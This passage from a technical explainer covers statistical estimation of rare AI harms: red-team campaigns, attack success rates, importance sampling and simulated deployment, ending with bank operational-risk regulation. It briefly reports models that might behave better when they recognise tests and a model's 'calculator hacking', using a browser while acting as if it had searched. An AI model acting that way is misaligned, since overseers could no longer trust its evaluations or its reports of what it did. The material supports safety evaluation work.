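| 10 campaigns | 29% | 8% |
| 5 campaigns | 54% | 10% |

(The exact calculation gives the chance that at least half the blocks are bad if each is bad with probability 1/4.)

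Making each campaign longer does not add blocks. Lovas and Tukora describe the same problem in sampling heaps of cement or ore, where grains from one spot resemble each other. Averaging many grains from that spot removes only local variation, so accuracy depends on the number of well-separated spots. If slight dependence remains between spots, one of their bounds requires 160 spots for 95% confidence, with a mixing coefficient of at most 0.0015 between any two. A heap has room for a limited number of separate spots, and there may likewise be few distinct ways to attack a model.

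Blocking by family can also make the estimate miss failures concentrated in one family. Suppose one of the 40 families fails on every wording with severity $L$, and all other outputs are harmless. The sample mean is 0.025$L$. If testers split the outputs randomly into 20 blocks of 50, about 72% of the blocks contain at least one of the 25 failures, and the median of the block means is typically 0.02$L$. But the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, because the blocks share families. If testers put two whole families in each block, the guarantee holds, but the median is zero because all the failures are in one block.

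When each campaign is a block, taking the median across blocks can hide a common failure. If three of ten independent campaigns find a way to make the model cause a severe loss and the other seven find nothing, the median is zero. Campaigns that share a judge, a team or a library of known attacks are not independent, however their results are grouped into blocks.

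## What happens when testers search for the worst cases?

A search can prove that a severe failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often users will meet that failure or whether a worse one exists. Its results depend on the model, but also on how long the testers searched, when they stopped and what they reported. Robust statistics can't remove this dependence, because its theorems assume that most observations come from a random sample. A better approach is to treat each whole red-team campaign as one observation, although the estimate describes only campaigns of that kind.

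### Three targets

A limit on "worst-case harm" could refer to at least three different quantities:

- the average severity over ordinary use
- the average severity over the attempts of a stated population of attackers
- the greatest severity that any reachable input can produce, meaning any input the deployed system would accept.

Suppose a known trick makes a model produce outputs of severity 100, an undiscovered trick would produce severity 10,000, and all other inputs are harmless. One ordinary input in 100,000 happens to contain the known trick, and attackers use it in 20% of their attempts. A tester finds it after 300 attempts and uses it for the remaining 700. The campaign's average severity is 70 and its worst is 100, and neither number matches any of the targets:

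| Target | True value | What the tester would need in order to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ordinary use | 0.001 | the probability of each input in ordinary use and in the search, to reweight the results |
| Average over attackers' attempts | 20 | evidence that real attackers choose inputs as the tester does |
| Worst reachable harm | 10,000 | a search of every kind of input, or an assumption about the kinds not tried |

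Kaur points out that a search that finds no harm puts no limit on harm in deployment unless something links the test inputs to those in deployment, because a harmful kind of input could be almost absent from the test and make up nearly all of deployment. Kaur also compared two standard sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of word similarity, the attack prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the queries. This doesn't show that the prompts are unlike real attacks, since the queries came from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

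### Effort, stopping and reporting

If a model has a 0.001 chance of producing a severe output on each attempt, the worst of 1,000 independent attempts will be severe 63% of the time. The table below compares this model (A) with one that produces severe outputs a tenth as often (B). The last column assumes that model A's severities follow the earlier Pareto distribution with $a$ = 1.5, where one output in 1,000 exceeds 100.

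| Attempts | Chance of a severe output, model A | Chance of a severe output, model B | Median worst severity, model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 28 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 128 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% | 593 |

Model B looks exactly as dangerous as model A if its testers make ten times as many attempts as model A's. The worst severity found also grows without limit as testers make more attempts. With this tail, it grows by a factor of about 4.6 for every tenfold increase in attempts.

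Stopping after a success makes severe outputs look more common than they are. Suppose testers of model A stop at the first severe output, or after 1,000 attempts if they find none, and report successes divided by attempts. The reported rate averages about 0.67%, nearly seven times the true rate of 0.1%, because early successes produce high estimates, such as 20% for a success on the fifth attempt. Testers can avoid this bias by fixing the number of attempts in advance. They can also continue until the $r$-th severe output, for a fixed $r \geq 2$, and estimate the rate as $(r-1)/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of attempts. Both methods assume that the attempts are independent.

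Stopping at the first severe result also makes the worst case look milder. With a budget of 10,000 attempts, the median worst severity is 593 when testers use the whole budget and about 159 when they stop at the first severity above 100.

Selective reporting hides the rate of severe outputs. If testers publish only severities above 100, the published values average 300 under this distribution. They would also average 300 for a model with a tenth as many severe outputs but the same tail shape. If the testers sampled at random and stated the number of attempts, a reader could work out that 300 is model A's CVaR at level 0.999. Without the number of attempts, the reader can't work out the level. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories,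 sampling plan and decision criteria before testing. A public register of campaigns would also show how many found nothing.

### When are attack success rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and the measurements must estimate them accurately. To define the quantities, testers specify a threat model with three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the attacker's resources and constraints. They must also say how several attempts at one goal combine into a success or a failure.

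The number of attempts per request can change which model or setting looks safer. Suppose one model always complies with 20% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while another has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. Both have a 20% success rate on a single attempt. With 49 attempts per request, the first model's rate is still 20%, but the second's is almost 100%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in two Llama 2 models. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts at each of 49 settings that controlled how randomly the model chose its words. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest randomness, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose steadily with randomness. More randomness made some prompts less likely to succeed, but it raised the chance for others from practically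 zero to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

In the comparison described earlier, one method had 392 responses per prompt and its rival had one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest using 392 of the 500 attack variants that the rival generated along the way, so that both methods have the same number of attempts. Even then, the comparison is unreliable if the prompts or the judge are poor. One benchmark reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts and found that complying would clearly violate the policy for one, arguably for seven and clearly not for two. They also cite a study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

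The same conditions apply to comparisons of worst severity. These conditions are easier to meet than those for a release threshold, because evaluators can test two models with the same attackers, budget and judge even if nobody knows how well those attackers represent the public.

### What robust statistics proves about contamination

Median-of-means also protects against contamination, the replacement of some observations by arbitrary values. As long as fewer than half the blocks contain a bad observation, the median stays within the range of the clean blocks' averages. With 10,000 outputs in 24 blocks, 13 bad outputs in 13 different blocks could make the estimate arbitrarily large, even though they are only 0.13% of the data. If up to a share $\eta$ of the $n$ outputs may be bad, protection requires more than $2\eta n$ blocks. For 10,000 outputs and $\eta$ = 1%, that is more than 200 blocks.

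*Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020) showed that median-of-means can tolerate contamination of up to half the data, with a worse constant in the error bound. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, extend the theory to adaptive contamination, in which an adversary sees the whole sample before choosing what to replace. They assume that the original outputs are independent, that their variance $\sigma^2$ is finite and that $\eta$ is at most 0.4. With a suitable number of blocks, the error is then at most

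$$C\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\eta}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ is a constant. If only a moment of order $p$ between 1 and 2 is finite, both square roots become powers of $1-1/p$, and the $p$-th root of that moment replaces $\sigma$. No estimator can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor.

The $\sqrt\eta$ term does not shrink as $n$ grows. For $\eta$ = 1% and $\delta$ = 5%, it is the larger term once the test has more than about 370 outputs, and adding more data after that helps little.

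This remaining error can be larger than the harm itself. In the earlier example, one output in 500 causes a loss $L$, so a test of 3,000 outputs contains about six losses. An adversary who may replace 1% of the outputs can change 30, enough to replace all six losses with harmless results. Every estimator then receives data with no losses, as if the model were harmless. The theorem still holds because the true mean, 0.002$L$, is smaller than $\sigma\sqrt\eta$, which is about 0.0045$L$.

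#### CVaR under oblivious contamination

Mulumudi and colleagues combine truncation with median-of-means to estimate CVaR:

1. Shuffle the outputs and split them into blocks.
2. For a candidate value $v$ of VaR, calculate $v+(X-v)^+/(1-q)$ for each output, and lower any result above a cap $B$ to $B$.
3. Average each block and take the median of the averages.
4. Repeat for other values of $v$ and report the smallest median.

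Their theorem requires non-negative severities, an upper limit $M$ on the average of $X^p$ for some $p$ between 1 and 2, and contamination of less than half the data by a fixed margin. The contamination must be oblivious, meaning that the adversary chooses the replacements without seeing the sample. Apart from constants and the dependence on $\delta$, the error is then at most

$$\frac{M^{1/p}}{1-q}\left[\left(\frac{d\log n}{n}\right)^{1-1/p}+\eta^{1-1/p}\right],$$

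where $d$ measures the complexity of the set of models under comparison. (The theorem as printed has a different power of $M$ in places, but this is the one that its proof gives.) Choosing the best cap requires knowing $M$ and $\eta$.

The proof also has a gap. It bounds the contaminated share of a block by $\eta+\gamma/4$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed constant, but later drops the $\gamma/4$, which does not shrink with $\eta$. Markov's inequality closes the gap. The contaminated share of a shuffled block averages $\eta$, so it is at most $10\eta$ with probability at least 90%, which restores the stated rate with a larger constant.

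Mulumudi and colleagues also show that the $\eta$ term is unavoidable. At $q$ = 0.99 and $p$ = 1.5, changing one case in 1,000 can change CVaR by $10M^{2/3}$, and changing one in a million can still change it by $M^{2/3}$.

#### If the contamination is adaptive

Their proof does not cover adaptive contamination because it requires the untouched outputs to remain a random sample. If an adversary removes the largest severities, the rest are no longer a random sample, even if the testers shuffle them. A similar rate may still hold, because for any fixed $v$, de Juan and Mazuelas's theorem applies to the average of $(X-v)^+$ under adaptive contamination and gives the same power of $\eta$. Neither paper proves the full result for CVaR.

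Blanc and Valiant (2024) prove a more general result in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. Any method that works under oblivious contamination also works under adaptive contamination if testers collect a much larger sample and run the method on a random part of it. A sample of order $n^4(\ln D)^2/\epsilon^4$ is enough, where $n$ is the number of observations the method uses, $D$ is the number of values that an observation could take after contamination, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted change in the probability of any outcome. For $n$ = 100 and $\epsilon$ = 0.1, this is about a trillion outputs before including the logarithmic factor and the unstated constant. They also give a problem that requires roughly $\sqrt N$ observations under oblivious deletion and roughly $N$ under adaptive deletion, so some increase is unavoidable.

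The two papers also define "oblivious" differently. Blanc and Valiant call any rule oblivious if it is fixed before sampling, even if it depends on an output's severity. Their definition includes a developer's advance decision to leave out every embarrassing result, but the CVaR theorem does not cover that rule.

### Are red-team findings contamination?

These theorems assume a random sample with some contamination. If deliberately chosen attacks count as contamination, an adaptive campaign is 100% contaminated, because the testers choose every attack, and no theorem applies. If a developer mixes 9,500 randomly sampled prompts with 500 from red-teamers, the contaminated share is 5% and the theorems do apply, but only to estimating average harm over ordinary use, with the red-teamers' findings treated as errors. The developer already knows to leave out those 500 prompts when estimating that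 average, and wanted the red-teamers' results for a different purpose.

Specialists in extreme values argue that robust methods need not throw away extremes. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) calls it a common misunderstanding that extreme values must be outliers. An outlier is an observation that does not fit the pattern of the rest, whatever its size. Dell'Aquila and Embrechts (2006), in *Extremes and robustness*, illustrate this with 300 simulated values, 95% from one skewed distribution and 5% from another with much lower values. Their robust estimator gave less weight to the low values but not to the largest ones. Dupuis and Victoria-Feser (2006), in *A robust prediction error criterion for Pareto modelling of upper tails*, judge observations by their distance from a fitted Pareto line. They find it "somewhat unnatural" to estimate a tail by always giving less weight to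 the top of the distribution.

This reply works for severe outputs that belong to a familiar tail, but the most important red-team finding may be a new kind of failure outside it. In another simulation, Dell'Aquila and Embrechts drew most values from a Pareto distribution with $a$ = 5 that starts at 1, where only one value in 100,000 exceeds 10. They replaced a small share with values from a similar distribution that starts at 10. When they had replaced less than 1% of the values, a robust estimator already estimated the main distribution's exponent more accurately than the usual method did. In a safety test, those few values above 10 could come from the new kind of failure.

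Robust methods address a real instability. Mulumudi and colleagues construct cases in which one of two options clearly has the lower CVaR, but changing a single observation can change which option has the lower plug-in estimate. The chance of drawing such a fragile sample falls no faster than about $n^{-(p-1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. Discarding the influential observation would not help, because the sample contains too little information about the tail.

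Robust methods are more useful for checking results. Dell'Aquila and Embrechts recommend using the weights these methods assign to observations to identify the influential ones. Testers could use the weights to choose which outputs a person should re-examine, then keep every severe output that proves genuine. This would catch judge errors and false reports, which are contamination in the ordinary sense.

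### Campaigns as observations

Applying statistics to a search is easiest to justify when the unit of analysis is the campaign. The developer defines a population of campaigns by the attackers' skill, their tools and access to the model, the number of attempts, the stopping rule and the judge. Independent testers each run one campaign drawn from that population, and the developer records the worst severity each tester finds. These recorded values are independent observations from a single distribution, even if the attempts within a campaign depend on one another.

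When testers search for the worst cases, the average of the worst severities they find estimates the worst severity that a similar attacker would find, on average, with the same budget. It does not estimate average harm over ordinary use, and it does not directly estimate the worst reachable harm. A larger budget changes the quantity that the average estimates.

Testers can draw some conclusions about this population without assuming anything about the tail. If they run 29 campaigns, they can be 95% confident that the highest severity they record is at least as large as the severity that only one campaign in ten exceeds. They would need 299 campaigns to have the same confidence for the severity that only one in 100 exceeds.

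The mean and CVaR of campaign maxima are as hard to estimate as those of single outputs. If attempts are independent and severities have a Pareto tail, the chance that the worst of $m$ attempts exceeds a large $x$ is about $mx^{-a}$, so the maxima have the same tail exponent as single outputs. For model A with 1,000 attempts, the median worst severity is 128 and the mean is about 268, so most small sets of campaigns would underestimate the mean. Bahadur and Savage's theorem still rules out an upper bound on the mean without further assumptions.

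A fitted curve could extend the results to rarer campaigns. Dell'Aquila and Embrechts give the standard limit for the maximum of many independent values, the generalized extreme value distribution:

$$P(\text{maximum}\le x)\approx\exp\left[-\left(1+\frac{\xi(x-\mu)}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right],$$

where $\mu$ and $\beta$ set the location and scale. Attempts in an adaptive campaign are not independent, so the theorem does not justify this curve for them, and testers would have to check the fit. *Robust and non asymptotic estimation of probability weighted moments* (2023) uses median-of-means to estimate the curve's parameters and finds that the method resists outliers much better than the classical one does. Here too, the outlier might be the ablest attacker.

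If attempts within a campaign were independent, testers could also convert results from one budget to another. If 10% of campaigns with 1,000 attempts find a severe output, then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of campaigns with 10,000 attempts would find one. Real attackers may do better because they learn, or worse because they run out of ideas.

Kaur also calculates how much a failed campaign lowers the odds that a model is unsafe. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign lowers the odds by a factor of nine. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns lower the odds by a factor of only 7.6. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, testers need a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. The measured rate will be too high if the model under test, unlike the reference model, recognises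 tests and behaves better during them.

The risk also depends on the number of attackers. As calculated earlier, if 59 campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is just below 5%, with 95% confidence. If 1,000 similar attackers try the model after release, about 50 could succeed at that rate. If one of them publishes the method, later attackers can start from it, and the original campaigns no longer represent those later attempts.

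## Can sampling reach rare severe cases and still give their probability?

Sampling can do both if testers know how much more often they drew each case than it would occur under the reference distribution. They can then oversample severe cases and correct for the oversampling. Researchers have used such methods on language models to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from a few hundred to a few thousand outputs. These methods supply the tail observations that plain sampling lacks, but the estimate still depends on the reference distribution and the judge.

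### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws cases from a distribution $g$ in which severe ones are common, then weights each case by how likely it was under the reference distribution $f$. If $h_i$ is 1 for a severe output and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability of a severe output is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i h_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

In the earlier example of a rare catastrophe, one output in 10,000 causes a loss of 1,000,000. Suppose all the losses come from an unusual kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the reference distribution, and one such prompt in ten causes a loss. A plain sample of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no losses. If testers instead pick an unusual prompt half the time, about 50 of their 1,000 outputs cause a loss. To correct for this oversampling, each of those outputs gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated probability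 is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 530,000 outputs to match that.

Replacing $h_i$ with the loss gives the mean loss, which is 100 here. Testers can also estimate CVaR by applying the same weights to the excesses over VaR. An ordinary red-team search gives no probability because nobody records the weights.

The method relies on testers knowing which prompts are likely to cause severe losses. Suppose one ordinary prompt in 10,000 also causes a loss, which doubles the true probability. About 95% of test runs contain no such failure, and their estimates centre on half the true value. When one does appear, its weight is 0.999/0.5, or about 2, which is 1,000 times the weight of the failures testers anticipated. The estimate is then about ten times too high.

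### When the weights are heavy-tailed

Weights can have a heavy tail even if severity does not. Suppose some feature $x$ of the outputs has density $e^{-x}$ under the reference distribution, but testers sample it with density $4e^{-4x}$. The weight is then $e^{3x}/4$, and the chance that it exceeds $t$ falls in proportion to $t^{-4/3}$. The estimate is still correct on average, but its variance can be infinite.

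Long responses cause a similar problem. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a response's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, a sample of 1,000 weighted 500-token responses is about as informative as seven equally weighted ones. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a few responses would have most of the total weight in any sample of practical size.

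The standard check is the Pareto-k diagnostic, developed by the statistician Aki Vehtari and colleagues. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights, as analysts do for large severities, and estimates the shape parameter $k$. The variance is finite if $k$ is below 0.5, but the usual cutoff for trusting an estimate is 0.7 because the sample size needed is still practical there. That size grows roughly like $10^{1/(1-k)}$, which is 100 at $k$ = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 10 billion at 0.9. The diagnostic uses only the weights that testers drew, so a low $k$ does not prove safety. In the two-prompt example, no weight exceeds 2, and the diagnostic would not reveal the missing failures.

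Testers also lose a simple upper bound on the probability of harm when the weights have no limit. If 1,000 plain samples are all harmless, that probability is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the samples come from another distribution, the bound is 0.3% times the largest possible weight, so it is useful only if that weight has a known limit.

### Sampling from a less safe model

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) tested importance sampling on very small models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often random inputs would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion inputs, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. With only 65,536 runs of the model, importance sampling gave better estimates than methods that extrapolated from the model's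 internal activity. Wu and Hilton still wanted alternatives, because importance sampling will probably fail when a triggering input is hard to find.

Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and look for rare harmful responses to it:

1. They find the direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it. The altered model refuses less often.
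2. They bring the altered model closer to the original, by blending the two models' probabilities for each token or by switching to the original after the first few tokens.
3. They use 10% of the prompts to choose the settings that best imitate the original model's own harmful responses.
4. They sample responses from the altered model, have a judge pick out the harmful ones, and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

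Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Importance sampling with 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with these brute-force estimates. Across all experiments, they report matching brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

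The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 samples contained no harmful response, so the method's accuracy is unconfirmed for the rarest failures. One published estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by brute-force sampling. The paper also reports no Pareto-k or similar diagnostic.

Step 2 affects how large the weights can get. If each token is sampled from a mixture that is half the original model, no single ratio can exceed 2, but the product over 100 tokens could still reach 2¹⁰⁰. Switching to the original model after five tokens lowers that limit to 32, because every later ratio is exactly 1.

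Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to attack the target. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator usually can't apply it to a proprietary model.

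#### Extrapolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but they extrapolate instead of weighting. They make intermediate models by blending the two versions' raw scores for each token. As the blend approaches the original, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line. If a half-and-half blend complies 10% of the time and a blend with 70% of the original complies 1% of the time, extending the line gives about 0.03% for the original.

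The test used Qwen 3 4B and prompts it never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to tell which prompts would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. The straight-line forecast sorted them as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many attempts, and better than importance sampling. But sorting is easier than estimating a probability, since a method that made every probability 100 times too high would sort the prompts equally well. The straight line is also only an observed pattern in one small model, and the forecast has no error bound.

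### A chain of conditional probabilities

Sequential Monte Carlo needs no less safe model and no access to weights. It splits one very small probability into several larger ones. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

$$P(F_m)=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m\mid F_{m-1}).$$

Eshra and colleagues apply this in RARETRAP, the method behind the artificial prompt distribution described earlier. They start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the most severe responses. They then make small random changes to the numbers that generated each of these prompts. They accept a change only if the response remains at least as severe as the cutoff for those 100, and the acceptance rule preserves the prompts' original relative probabilities. After 900 trials, they again have 1,000 prompts, all from the worst tenth, and they repeat the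 steps.

One run measured how often Qwen3-14B fell into near-total repetition, defined as a score of at least 0.99:

| Repetition score of at least | Share of the previous level | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.57 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.65 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 41% | 0.041% |

The run took 3,700 evaluations. If the prompts at each level were independent, the estimate's standard error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would need about 86,000 evaluations to match it. The real error is probably larger, because the new prompts resemble the ones they came from.

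#### What RARETRAP found

The study covered ten open-weight models plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It measured wasted computing resources rather than dangerous content, looking for responses of at least 20,000 tokens and, for the open-weight models, extreme repetition. Eshra and colleagues stopped after plain sampling of 200 prompts only if at least 20 of them triggered the behaviour, which happened in 16 of the 40 open-weight cases. The rest took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 reached the length limit for about 1.3% of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 0.034% at its high setting, though its provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts.

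The estimates varied greatly with the prompt distribution. A small "surrogate" model determines how random numbers become prompts, and changing the surrogate changes the prompts:

| Model and behaviour | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B | Prompts from another surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B, long responses | 0.93% | 54.5% (the model itself) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, long responses | 1.8% | 30.5% (the model itself) |
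| Mistral-7B, long responses | 9.0% | 1.9% (the model itself) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, repetition | 5.0% | 0.09% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |

Qwen3.8-27B would fail a 1% release threshold for repetition under one set of prompts and pass easily under the other. Even with the same surrogate, lengthening the prompts from 20 to 80 tokens cut Qwen3-14B's estimated rate of long responses from 1% to 0.09%. Comparisons between models may be more stable, but only two models were tested with the same two surrogates. Their order stayed the same for both behaviours, although the gap for long responses shrank from 55-fold to 13-fold.

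Eshra and colleagues checked four cases against plain sampling, and in each one the average of five runs fell inside the plain estimate's 95% interval. They make no claim about accuracy at much smaller probabilities. Single runs can give inconsistent estimates. Qwen3-14B's estimate was 0.39% for responses of at least 20,000 tokens and 0.76% for at least 32,768, although under the same distribution the second probability can't be higher than the first.

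This method works well for response length because length increases gradually. But a judge that scores dangerous content may give nearly every response a zero, and then the method can't tell which prompts are closer to a serious failure. If a model is harmless except when a prompt contains one rare trigger phrase, no series of milder failures leads to that phrase.

### Certifying conversations

Plain sampling can also give a guaranteed interval if testers define the distribution precisely. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* for conversations in which an attacker approaches a harmful goal indirectly. For each of 68 goals, such as making a toxin, they collected 100 related but milder questions and linked those with similar meanings. They then defined several ways of drawing a conversation from these questions. In the adaptive version, the next question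 tends to be closer to the goal if the model answered the last one and further away if it refused.

Each whole conversation counts as one trial, as each adaptive campaign did earlier. Wang and colleagues drew 50 conversations for each goal under each distribution and calculated 95% intervals for the chance of a catastrophic answer. For cybercrime goals, the median interval for DeepSeek-R1 was 72% to 94% when the questions came in random order and some had a jailbreak attached. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 3% to 21% under the same distribution but 20% to 47% under the adaptive one.

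These intervals are useful for showing that a model is unsafe, but not for showing that a catastrophic answer is rare. Even 50 harmless conversations leave an upper limit of 7.1% on the probability of a catastrophic answer, and lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 37,000 harmless conversations for each goal. The guarantee covers only sampling error and holds only if the judge, GPT-4o, is right.

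### Simulating deployment

OpenAI has worked on the opposite problem of getting a realistic reference distribution. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts the failures. OpenAI's test on 54,218 coding tasks, described earlier, works the same way.

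For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared them with the rates after release. Most forecasts across three releases were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software. Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, but they usually did better for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

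The method measures rare failures poorly because it is plain sampling. A simulation of one million conversations has only a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. After release, OpenAI audited about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. The audit could rule out only kinds that occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations, and only assuming it would have detected any kind that appeared at least ten times. At a billion queries a day, a failure just below that limit would occur nearly 30,000 times daily.

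Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. This would combine importance sampling with a realistic reference distribution. However, past conversations would still contain few examples of attacks or uses that appear only after the new model's release.

### What more tail observations cannot fix

Testers can reweight the same samples to estimate the probability of failure under more than one reference distribution. In the first example, unusual prompts make up 0.1% of ordinary use and have a weight of 0.002. If they make up 10% of attackers' attempts, their weight for that population is 0.2, and the same 50 failures give a probability of 1% instead of 0.01%. Testers can report both numbers without running a new test, but someone still has to decide which population the release threshold applies to.

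Taking more samples also doesn't correct a judge's false alarms, which can outnumber real failures when harm is rare. Importance sampling can make this worse in a small test. In the first example, a single false alarm on an ordinary prompt has 1,000 times the weight of an expected failure.

Importance sampling could, in theory, estimate heavy-tailed losses very well. For the Pareto distribution with $a$ = 1.5, testers could instead draw severities from one with $a$ = 0.5. Every weighted severity would then be exactly 3, the true mean, so one output would be enough. But choosing this distribution requires already knowing the tail. Testers can get the probability of each response from the language model, but not the loss the response would cause.

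RARETRAP comes closest to measuring a real cost, since every token uses computing time. Under one prompt distribution, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote at least 20,000 tokens for 16% of prompts and at least 100,000 for 11.5%. A power law through those two points has a tail exponent of only about 0.2. Eshra and colleagues observe that a response that fails to stop tends to continue until it reaches the limit. These runaway responses add about 3,200 tokens to the average response when the limit is 20,000 tokens, and at least 11,500 when it is 100,000. The average cost therefore depends mainly on the provider's limit.

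## What happened when bank regulators relied on tail estimates?

Bank regulators use tail estimates to set a bank's minimum capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before the bank fails. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, let banks model their own rare operational losses, then withdrew the method because the results were too variable and hard to compare. For trading losses, it replaced VaR with CVaR. That rule remains in force, but a 2026 study found that common ways of estimating CVaR understate banks' risk.

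### The once-in-a-thousand-years loss

Operational losses come from fraud, lawsuits, human error and failed systems. Under the Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA), a bank could use its own model to set capital for these losses if its supervisor agreed. The model had to meet a standard comparable to VaR at level 0.999 for the total loss in one year. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) left the choice of distribution to the bank but required four inputs: at least five years of the bank's own losses (three at first), losses at other banks, experts' scenarios, and indicators of the bank's business and controls.

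Many banks used the loss distribution approach, which the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance for Data, Modeling, and Model Risk Management* (2014) describes:

1. Sort past losses into categories, such as fraud in retail banking.
2. For each category, fit one distribution to the number of losses per year and another to their size.
3. Simulate a year by drawing a number of losses, drawing a size for each and adding them up.
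4. Repeat this many times. Shevchenko recommends at least 100,000 simulated years for this level.
5. Combine the categories and find the total that only one simulated year in 1,000 exceeds.

Simulating more years makes the estimate more precise but adds no information about the tail, so the estimate will still be wrong if the fitted distribution is wrong.

### How heavy were the tails?

The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 10.6 million losses, totaling €59.6 billion, submitted by 119 banks. The 20 largest losses made up 29.5% of that total.

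The published totals suggest a tail exponent $a$ near 1. Losses of €20,000 or more averaged about €312,000, and the largest 20 made up about a third of the total value of these losses. A typical sample of the same size from a Pareto distribution starting at €20,000 would match both figures if $a$ were about 0.97. This check is rough because it pools very different banks and kinds of loss, and it cannot establish whether the mean is finite.

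Banks usually need more capital if they assume that losses in different business lines occur together, but the Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2009), a survey of 42 banks, notes that this may fail when the mean loss is infinite. Suppose two business lines have the same Pareto tail with $a$ = 0.7, which gives an infinite mean. If their losses are independent, the combined VaR at a high level is about $2^{1/0.7}$, or 2.7, times the VaR of one line. If they always lose the same amount together, the factor is only 2. With $a$ = 1.5, the mean is finite and independence gives a factor of about 1.6, so assuming that losses occur together does require more capital.

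### One more loss, or a slightly different exponent

A bank with €100 billion in assets shows how sensitive the 0.999 level is. The typical bank in the 2008 exercise had 0.82 losses of €20,000 or more per year for each €1 billion in assets, so this bank would have 82 a year and 410 in five years. Suppose their sizes follow an exact Pareto distribution starting at €20,000. At such an extreme level, one huge loss usually dominates the year's total, so

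$$\text{VaR}_{0.999} \approx €20{,}000\times\left(\frac{82}{0.001}\right)^{1/a}.$$

| Tail exponent $a$ | VaR of the annual loss at level 0.999 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | €0.59 billion |
| 1.0 | €1.6 billion |
| 0.9 | €5.8 billion |

With 410 losses and a true exponent of 1, the standard error of the estimated $a$ is about 0.05, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.1. The bank therefore could not tell whether it needed €0.6 billion or €5.8 billion, even though it knew the exact form of the distribution. One more loss of €1 billion would raise an estimate of €1.6 billion by about 31%.

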